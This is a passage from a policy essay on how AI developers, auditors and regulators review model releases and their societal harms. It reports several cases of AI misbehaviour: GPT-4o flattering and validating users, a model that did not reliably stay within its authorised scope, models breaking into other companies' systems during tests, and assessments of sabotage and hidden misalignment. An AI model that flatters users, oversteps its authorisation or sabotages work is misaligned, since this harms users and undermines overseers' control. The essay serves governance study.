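| Challenger | Colleagues, and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | The governance body | Internal audit, mostly afterwards |
| Decider | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | The governance body | Executive officers or their delegates |
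| Overruler | Board and Trust, whose approval is necessary only in marginal-risk cases | Board | Ordinary company authority | Board |

A finding that a warm tone makes medical advice worse would probably bypass all four chains and go to a product manager, who would have no guidance from the four documents on how to decide.

### What counts as low enough

In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. To judge whether the risk is acceptable, it reviews the model's risk tiers and adds safety margins. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold.

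Writing down such conditions would work well for societal effects. The developer of the warm model could write that it accepts the risk of dependence because fewer than 2% of users talk to the product for more than an hour a day. If monitoring later showed 5%, the company would have to decide again, even without proof that users had been harmed.

OpenAI's frameworks don't specify how small a probability of severe harm is acceptable, and the 2025 version requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after that version, argues that the framework's sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Two executives could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence and both claim to have followed the framework.

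A developer can also change its rule just when the rule starts to matter. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When the company announced its rewrite of the framework in August 2026, it had already found that Astra might be at that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the rating and set out stronger safeguards for Astra's release. Those safeguards may be good, but the company was working out its standard for such models while a finished one awaited release.

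A rule that depends on capability also fails when the company misjudges the capability. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. No committee could have caught this by checking the safeguards against the capability estimate, because the two matched.

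Safety cases, which Google DeepMind already requires, shift the burden of proof to the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. For the warm model, the developer would have to show that patients who ask about chest pain get adequate advice, not just that no one has complained.

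### Weighing risk against benefit

Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss, for each threat, the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. They must then give an overall rating and explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. Microsoft's officers must see a case both that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

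Any release involves some trade-off, and writing it down is more honest. But many small benefits, added together, can justify almost anything. Suppose the warm model saves ten million users five minutes a week, which is about 43 million hours a year, or £430 million at £10 an hour. Suppose its medical advice also contributes to 40 deaths a year. At £2 million per life, those deaths count for £80 million, so the launch looks easy to justify.

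If the developer could send medical questions to the colder version, it would prevent 35 of the deaths and lose 1% of the benefit, or about £4 million a year. That option makes launching the warm model everywhere look indefensible. The first calculation missed this because it compared the warm model only with having no warm model at all. The decider should compare it with the best version the company could realistically ship, much as American agencies have to study alternatives in an environmental impact statement.

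The sum also doesn't show who is harmed. The people who save five minutes are mostly different from the people who ignore a heart attack, so a company that weighs one group's gains against the other's losses is making a moral choice that doesn't appear in the spreadsheet. Whoever makes the decision should have to defend that choice in a sentence or two.

### If another company's model is just as risky

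Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. It changed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that society cares about the total risk from all developers, which one company can't control. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, it says, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

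The company can therefore use marginal risk to justify a release. But if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must discuss how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits continuing would bring, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its own models pose a significant absolute risk.

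Anthropic also made two promises that could require it to delay. If it clearly leads with a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. These promises apply only when Anthropic knows a good deal about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't.

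OpenAI's clause on rivals is narrower. If another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI says it would first have to confirm the release rigorously, and would make the change only if:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change publicly;
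- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Other companies' models can also affect a launch even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the framework's special clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from comparable models already in use.

The case for this kind of reasoning is strongest when holding a model back would achieve little. Suppose the warm model would seriously harm 1,000 people a year, and 40% of its users would otherwise switch to a rival's equally warm product. Holding it back would prevent 600 cases, because the other 400 would happen anyway. If the rival's product were twice as dangerous and half the users switched, holding the warm model back would prevent no harm, and users would lose its benefits. A regulator who ignored this could make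 people less safe by punishing the better product.

But the result depends on the company's guess about where its users would go, and the company profits from a high estimate of how many would switch to a rival. In the example with the equally dangerous rival, an estimate that 90% would switch cuts the marginal harm from 600 cases to 100. Few companies know enough about a competitor's safeguards to choose between these figures.

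The second problem is that every developer can use the same argument. Suppose each accepts a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. Starting from 100 expected cases a year, ten releases that each added the full 10% would take the total to about 259. Every release would comply with the rule, and every developer could point to the others. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival limits this increase but doesn't prevent it, because a company can meet the condition by being slightly safer than a very unsafe competitor. A company's own release also changes the market, and may be the reason its rivals are hurrying.

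Marginal reasoning also suits some harms better than others. If a free model already gives a novice clear instructions for a known poison, a second model that gives the same instructions may add little risk. Dependence on a chatbot is different, because each product creates it in its own users. A developer can't excuse how it treats its users by saying that a competitor treats other people just as badly. At most, it can make that argument about users who would otherwise have switched to the competitor.

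A company could consider what its rivals are likely to do, but limit how much this counts by setting a ceiling on absolute harm. The ceiling would not rise because a rival was careless. Below it, rivals' likely behaviour may help the company decide between two versions of a product. Above it, the company could ask its board for an exception and publish the reason.

### How OpenAI shipped a model that agreed too much

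OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Within days, users posted examples of the model praising poor ideas and agreeing with nearly everything. The company later acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This raised concerns about mental health, emotional reliance and risky behaviour.

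OpenAI had made several changes at once to make better use of user feedback, the product's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The update went through the usual checks. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. Experts also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no launch test measured it.

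OpenAI then released the update on the strength of encouraging numbers, despite a few people's unease, and has since called this the wrong decision. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many the update harmed.

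The testers in this story had noticed something, but they were challengers without any power. Nobody had to answer them in writing, and a dissatisfied tester couldn't delay the decision. The measurements that conflicted with their view were also biased, because an A/B test that counts satisfaction will tend to favour a model that flatters users. A better decider might have asked why experienced people disliked a version that new users enjoyed.

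OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It said it would approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, build tests for flattery, let some users try updates early and announce even subtle changes. These rules would probably have helped in April, but they don't specify how many testers have to object or who decides whether an objection is serious enough. Good A/B results could therefore still outweigh testers' concerns.

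### A release that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

Better evidence explains part of the difference from 2025. An agent that goes beyond its instructions in a test has done something a reviewer can point to, whereas GPT-4o's testers had only an impression. By the later case, OpenAI's models had also broken into another company's systems, so its leaders had good reason to take a warning about unauthorised behaviour seriously. In April 2025 they were considering what they took to be a fairly subtle update to a popular product. These two cases don't show whether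 the company has become more cautious in general or only about the failure that had just embarrassed it.

Developers have occasionally held a model back for broader social reasons. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and generate spam. It released smaller versions first and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2022, Google decided against a public demo of Imagen, its text-to-image model, citing possible misuse and signs that the model reproduced social stereotypes. Google later released versions of Imagen to the public.

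Both decisions concerned research models that no large group of users was waiting for. No developer is widely known to have delayed a flagship chat model because a study found that it would damage people's health, jobs or trust in the news, though a company could have done so without announcing it. Such delays might be rare because harmful effects become a reason to act only after launch, as happened with GPT-4o.

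### Two legal models

The GDPR, the European privacy law, protects one of the four roles. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and any organisation that has one must ask for the officer's advice when it carries out a DPIA. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.

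The data protection officer advises and monitors but doesn't decide. In 2023, in a case about the German chipmaker X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice held that an officer has a conflict of interest if another part of the job involves deciding why and how personal data is processed. The people who decide can reject the officer's advice, though European regulators recommend that they record why. If a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) shows that a high risk would remain, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

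With an officer like this, the testers' doubts about GPT-4o would have gone to someone the product team couldn't dismiss, and OpenAI would have needed a written reason for launching anyway. It might still have launched. The officer also has to hear about the problem in time, and one adviser can't examine everything in a company that releases something every week.

American environmental law requires an agency to study the consequences of a decision but leaves the decision to the agency. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State argued that the Forest Service had not properly planned how to reduce the damage. The Supreme Court sided with the Forest Service, writing that the statute "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Under the statute, the agency could have permitted the resort even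 if it expected the whole local herd of mule deer to disappear, as long as it had studied the consequences first.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) narrowed what agencies have to examine. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found that the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed, describing the statute as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". It told courts to defer substantially to agencies on the scope of a study, and held that the board did not have to assess separate projects that the railway might lead to.

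Under a similar rule, the developer of a frontier model could leave a hospital's triage assistant out of its assessment because it is another company's project. That would exclude a large share of the model's effects. The Court was addressing a real problem, since endless studies can stop useful building, and a developer can't trace every consequence of every customer's product. But unlike a railway board, which has no authority over refineries, a model developer writes its customers' contracts and can switch off their access.

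Neither legal model guarantees a better outcome, because decision-makers can still go ahead unless a regulator intervenes. But the privacy officer makes it harder for them to silence someone who objects, and with an environmental statement on record they can't as easily claim ignorance.

### When the duty becomes a form

Andrew Selbst, a law professor, expects companies to reshape any duty to assess their algorithms to suit themselves. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he distinguishes two aims of such a duty. The first is to get firms to consider social harm while they can still change the design, and the second is to produce records policymakers can learn from. Regulators depend on firms for both, because only the firm knows the system well enough to write the assessment.

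Selbst draws on research into how organisations respond to law. Their lawyers want to avoid liability and their managers want to keep projects moving, so a duty to think about harm can gradually be reduced to completing a form. The staff who complete it may be sincere, but after a few years they know which wording gets approved, and new colleagues learn that wording before they learn about the harm. Selbst therefore thinks the first aim will be difficult to achieve in the short term. He is more hopeful about the second, since regulators can learn something even from patchy records, and about a slow change in professional culture.

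Something similar could happen to the acceptance rule for the warm model. The first decider might read the section on chest pain and ask for another test, while the fortieth might sign because the last 39 launches passed. California alleges a problem of this general kind at OpenAI in a lawsuit filed in November 2026, which accuses the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the allegation.

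In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that developers should have an internal audit team that is independent of management and reports to the board, as large companies in other industries already do. The auditors would examine whether the company's risk management works, give directors a more accurate picture than executives might, and offer employees somewhere to take their concerns, but they would not decide on releases.

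An auditor could pick 20 launches from the past year and check whether the company approved each one before or after the challenger's comments arrived. If it approved four of them before, the directors would learn that the review was sometimes a formality. Someone reading the 20 assessments one at a time would have missed this. Schuett doesn't claim that internal audit is sufficient. Auditors work for the company, they may not understand the models well, and a board that ignores the chief executive's critics can also ignore the auditors.

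Another weakness comes earlier in the process, when companies approve their risk models. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies whose frameworks they scored did this only internally. A risk model describes how a capability could lead to harm, so it determines which tests the company runs and which safeguards it builds. If everyone who approves it overlooks the same harm, the author, the challenger and the auditor can all do their jobs properly and still miss it.

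### An allocation for the warm chat model

The developer could divide the work like this:

| Role | Who | Power | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A small assessment team outside the product group | Sees all the tests and logs | Depends on the product group to explain what it has built |
| Challenger | An impact officer with a fixed term, whom only the board can remove | Can hold a launch for ten working days and must receive a written answer | May save objections for the worst cases to avoid seeming difficult |
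| Decider | One named executive who doesn't run the product | Signs the decision and the reasons | Still benefits if the company grows |
| Overruler | A board committee, with one director available at short notice | Can stop or reverse a launch | Knows mostly what the company tells it |
| Auditor | An internal audit team that reports to the same committee | Checks a sample of decisions afterwards | Finds problems after people have used the product |

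The ten-day hold is the important addition to the arrangements at the four companies. It allows time for another test but is too short to stop a product through delay alone, which addresses OpenAI's worry about a filibuster. If the decider still disagrees when the hold ends, the objection should go to the committee before the launch. A tester who can't yet quantify a problem should also be able to use a hold, as long as she can show some of the conversations that bother her.

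The company also needs an acceptance rule, and should write it before the results arrive:

1. The upper estimate of serious harm from medical advice is no more than 100 people a month across all users.
2. No group that the assessors can identify suffers harm at more than three times the average rate.
3. Any claim about benefits compares the model with the best alternative version.
4. The behaviour of rivals can support a request for an exception, but can't change the limits.
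5. If an effect is marked "not rated", the decider explains in writing why the launch can't wait for the missing study.

On the earlier estimates, the warm model fails the first test. The executive could still launch it if medical questions went to the colder version and a new estimate for that arrangement was below 100. She would also have to address emotional dependence under the fifth test. A limited release to adults with a follow-up after three months might be defensible, but a promise to look into the problem without a date would not be.

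The limit of 100 injured people a month is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and somebody inside the company chose it. A product team that had seen early results might argue for 500, so the board should set the number, publish it, and announce any change before the launch that would benefit from it. Some directors may be uncomfortable signing their names to that much harm, but this would at least show that they understand what they are approving.

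The full procedure takes little staff time if the company reserves it for full assessments. If the impact officer and one colleague each spent three days per assessment, eight assessments a year would take 48 working days in total. Delay would cost the company more than this staff time. A ten-day hold on a product that earns £1 million a day could postpone £10 million in revenue, and colleagues will often raise that figure with the officer. Her fixed term protects her job, but colleagues could still leave her out of the meeting where they set the launch date.

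## Review by outside experts, auditors and regulators

At the company that develops the warm chat model, the people who write the assessment, challenge it and make the decision are all employees. An outside reviewer may find it easier to conclude that the model's medical advice is unsafe. How much an outside review helps depends on who chose the reviewer, whether the company can stop publication, and whether anyone must act on a bad finding.

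### Advice, commentary, audit and veto

| Form of review | Who picks and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The company | Whatever the company shares | Nothing, unless the company agrees |
| Published commentary | Usually the company picks, and some reviewers refuse payment | A private version of the assessment, sometimes with data and interviews | Awkward questions from staff, directors and the press |
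| Audit against a standard | The company, from firms that meet certain tests | The records and systems that the standard covers | A formal opinion, and usually a plan to fix the failures |
| Regulator's approval or veto | The law appoints the regulator, and taxes or compulsory fees pay for it | Whatever it can legally demand | An order, a fine or a ban |

Suppose a cardiologist finds that the warm model plays down chest pain. If she is an adviser bound to secrecy, she can only tell the company and hope it acts. If she can publish, patients and journalists will hear about it. If she is an auditor, she could report that the model exceeds the company's limit of 100 injured people a month, and the company would have to respond. Only a regulator could keep the model off the market against the company's wishes.

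Canada's peer review of government systems falls between advice and commentary. For systems rated Level II or above, a department must consult qualified experts, who may be academics, officials from elsewhere in government, non-profit researchers or a specialist firm. The department chooses the experts and pays any fee. It must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use, so it can't quietly ignore a critical review. But a negative review doesn't block the system, and the department can write the summary itself.

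### Anthropic's rules for external review

Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic has to complete a full external review only if a Risk Report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The public version must also be "significantly redacted", meaning it omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets the second condition.

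A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

The Trust can fill some of the gap. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The review can cover the whole report or one section and can be public or private. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust had not used this power for the August report and should at least do so next time.

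Anthropic's rules on who may review a report are stricter than most:

- reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead;
- their income, reputation and success must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies;
- the reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic;
- nor can the individual reviewers or their superiors, who also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

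Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust look at the report. That would be a clear improvement, because directors could consider the reviewers' objections before making a decision.

Reviewers must say whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claim, and what would reduce the risk further. They also judge the redactions in the public version, including whether Anthropic's reasons for them are sound and whether the missing material matters to any disagreement. For a full review, Anthropic removes only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers may not reveal confidential information, but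 can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about the company.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is closer to an audit, but it doesn't cover whether the company's judgements were right.

### What METR found in 2026

Most of the published reviews came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. It reviewed Anthropic's work repeatedly during the year and each time accepted the conclusion on risk but criticised some of the evidence or reasoning behind it.

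In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR expected Anthropic to replace the public version with something close to the second, so the company evidently revised the report during the review. METR found the evidence in the later version generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's tests for hidden bad behaviour were.

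The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a staff survey about how people used the model, that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

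A reviewer who knew only what was in the report could not have made that last step. Similarly, a doctor who received only the warm model's test results could point out that 500 questions are too few to detect a small rise in errors, but she would need clinic records to say whether patients were being harmed.

Two further reviews covered Anthropic's report of August 2026. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of the report. The second was much deeper. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),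 METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it concluded that the public report understated how much AI development was speeding up.

Whether Anthropic must provide a full review depends partly on how much its progress has accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who read the evidence and Anthropic's policy as suggesting that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" part of its threshold. Because the range is compatible with the company having crossed that part or not, Anthropic has to make a close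 call about whether it owes the public a full review, although in this case it had invited reviewers in anyway.

The reviews also took months. Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, and the two reviews appeared 67 and 83 days later. The second came nearly four months after the report's coverage date. These reviews may not have been subject to the 30-day target, and the second involved far more work than could be done in a month. But a product that changes every two weeks would have gone through about six versions in 83 days.

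Outside reviewers can unintentionally help uncover incidents just by asking for files. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts that METR had requested, staff found some that their search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious.

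METR also compared companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than in its earlier work. Assessors can choose their own questions in an assessment like this, whereas someone reviewing a company's report starts with the company's argument.

### Secrecy and the right to veto

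Anthropic could redact any passage of the October review or veto its publication, but did neither. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, METR changed some wording after comments from the company but kept all its conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers who know that the company can suppress their work may soften it in advance. The terms were also weaker than those in Anthropic's policy for a full review, which lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. METR expected different terms in future.

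Secrecy can keep outside reviewers from publishing much of their evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

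Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the redacted details commercially sensitive and feared that they would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if faster progress is the danger. But McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so the person in charge of carrying out its safety policy was among those defending the redactions.

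This argument for secrecy applies much less to societal harms. A rival would gain little from learning that a warm tone makes patients underestimate chest pain, and its own users might benefit from the finding. Patient records need protection, and a developer may have reason to hide the exact wording of a safeguard that people could evade. But it would struggle to justify hiding an error rate or the number of people harmed. A reasonable rule would let the developer remove particular facts for stated reasons but give it no control over the reviewers' conclusions.

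### Can a reviewer depend on the company?

METR refuses payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but its *Featured Research* discloses that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (credits for using their models). A company that disliked a review could stop providing either, and METR needs access to do the evaluations on which its reputation largely rests.

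Social ties can also compromise a reviewer's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. He argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

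Anthropic's rules partly meet this objection by excluding reviewers who live with its employees or are in a relationship with them, but they allow friendship, a shared office and the hope of a future job. METR's record counts against the suggestion that it flatters the companies it reviews. It publicly pointed out that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, and it published an unwelcome finding in November, the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Gyges's objection about authority is stronger, because nothing obliged Anthropic to act on either finding.

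Gyges was responding to a pledge that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported the idea, according to KSL. Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October.

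Security specialists disagreed about how much this would achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand calls it the oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell replies that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in August. Six people reading one a minute each, eight hours a day for 230 days a year, would need about 726 years to read them all.

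Evaluators would therefore have to rely on samples or AI tools. Anthropic used Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged. An outside team should use another developer's model for at least part of this work, because Claude might overlook misbehaviour that it is prone to itself.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. American national banks pay for their supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't remove an examiner for questioning a bad loan. Developers could copy this arrangement by paying into a common fund from which an independent body hires and assigns reviewers, so that no company could dismiss its reviewers.

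### Nobody was reviewing the societal effects

None of METR's published reviews in 2026 covered medical advice, emotional dependence, discrimination or trust in the news, and neither did the reports it reviewed. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers sabotage, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic asks reviewers four questions about whether a report gives enough information on "the identified risks", so a reviewer could answer all of them without mentioning a harm that the company had left out.

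The expertise rule has a similar effect. An expert in how models cheat on tests for dangerous capabilities is well suited to reviewing a claim about sabotage, but may not know how a worried patient reads a reassuring sentence.

Outsiders study social harm, as Common Sense Media did when it tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents, but they usually have no access to the company's logs. Facebook was an early exception. It commissioned a two-year civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a civil liberties lawyer, and published the final report in July 2020. The auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", including leaving up President Trump's misleading posts about voting. An auditor chosen by the company can evidently be blunt about a social harm, but Facebook was free to decide which recommendations to follow.

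The auditors could refer to decades of civil rights law, but nobody has agreed how much emotional dependence is too much. One reviewer might object if 2% of users talk to the product for over an hour a day, while another might see comfort for people who would otherwise be alone. An audit therefore needs a standard, and at present that would have to be the developer's own acceptance rule. The auditor could check whether the company had measured harm honestly and kept to its limit, and could say separately that the limit was too generous.

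Experts have no special authority to decide how much harm a benefit justifies. A doctor can estimate how many people a warm model will harm and how many it will comfort, but her training doesn't qualify her to decide how many injuries would outweigh the comfort. Reviewers should report such a conflict without settling it, set out what each group would gain or lose, and record where patients and other affected people disagree. Somebody accountable to the public should then set the limit on acceptable harm. Until the law gives someone that role, the company's board will set the limit in private, and it has good reason to publish its decision because the public will be affected.

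### Yearly audits under European law

Very large platforms in the EU already undergo audits that cover some societal risks. Article 37 of the DSA requires an audit at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The platform picks the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor has a right of access to relevant data and premises.

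The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them. It must publish the audit and its own risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential material.

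The first audits appeared in late 2024, and several platforms, including X, received negative overall opinions. That is a better sign than if every platform had passed, because it shows that auditors don't always give paying clients the opinion they might want. But a negative opinion can come from one faulty form as well as from a serious danger to children, so readers can learn very little from the overall result without the details.

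The lack of a standard caused more trouble. The DSA contains terms such as "diligently" that auditors can't apply until someone defines them, and platforms supplied many of the benchmarks themselves. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, warned that audits would push platforms towards rules that are easy to count and document. An auditor can confirm that a platform held the required meetings about teenagers' mental health, but that doesn't show that any teenager is better off, and most of these audits didn't try to show it.

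Publication was also slow. Platforms completed their first risk assessments around August 2023, and the public saw them about 15 months later. If a chat model's assessment were published on the same timetable, the model would probably be replaced before outsiders could read it.

In December 2025, the European Commission issued the first penalty, fining X €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The Commission had opened that investigation two years earlier, before any DSA audit existed, so the audits did not lead directly to the fine. Audits may still give the Commission evidence for later cases, but when a platform disagrees with an audit, the audit won't have much effect unless a regulator follows it with a decision.

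### When a regulator can say no

Article 36 of the GDPR requires an organisation to consult its data protection authority if a high risk remains after a DPIA. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more in a complex case. A lack of reply doesn't count as approval. The authority can also use its other powers, including a ban.

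The trigger is the weak point because the organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is high. A company that wants to avoid the wait can write down another safeguard and rate the risk as medium. The developer with £1 million a day in revenue would have a strong reason to do this, since a 14-week delay would cost it about £98 million.

Regulators can act without an invitation from the developer. In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection authority said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment. Google launched Bard there a month later, with more information for users and changes to their privacy controls, and promised the authority a further report after three months. This is probably the closest example of a chat model being held back because it lacked an impact assessment. The improvements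 concerned personal data, not the quality of Bard's advice.

Italy's data protection authority went further in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks and returned with new privacy notices and age checks. Millions of people had already used ChatGPT by then, and those in Italy who relied on it for work lost access overnight. A review before launch would have disrupted them less because they would not yet have depended on the product.

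Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use similar powers under the AI Act over the most capable general-purpose models. Developers don't need permission to launch these models, but the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model or order it off the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

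Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. This is one of the few duties that extend expert review beyond weapons and sabotage. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help train more. Meta declined to sign the code.

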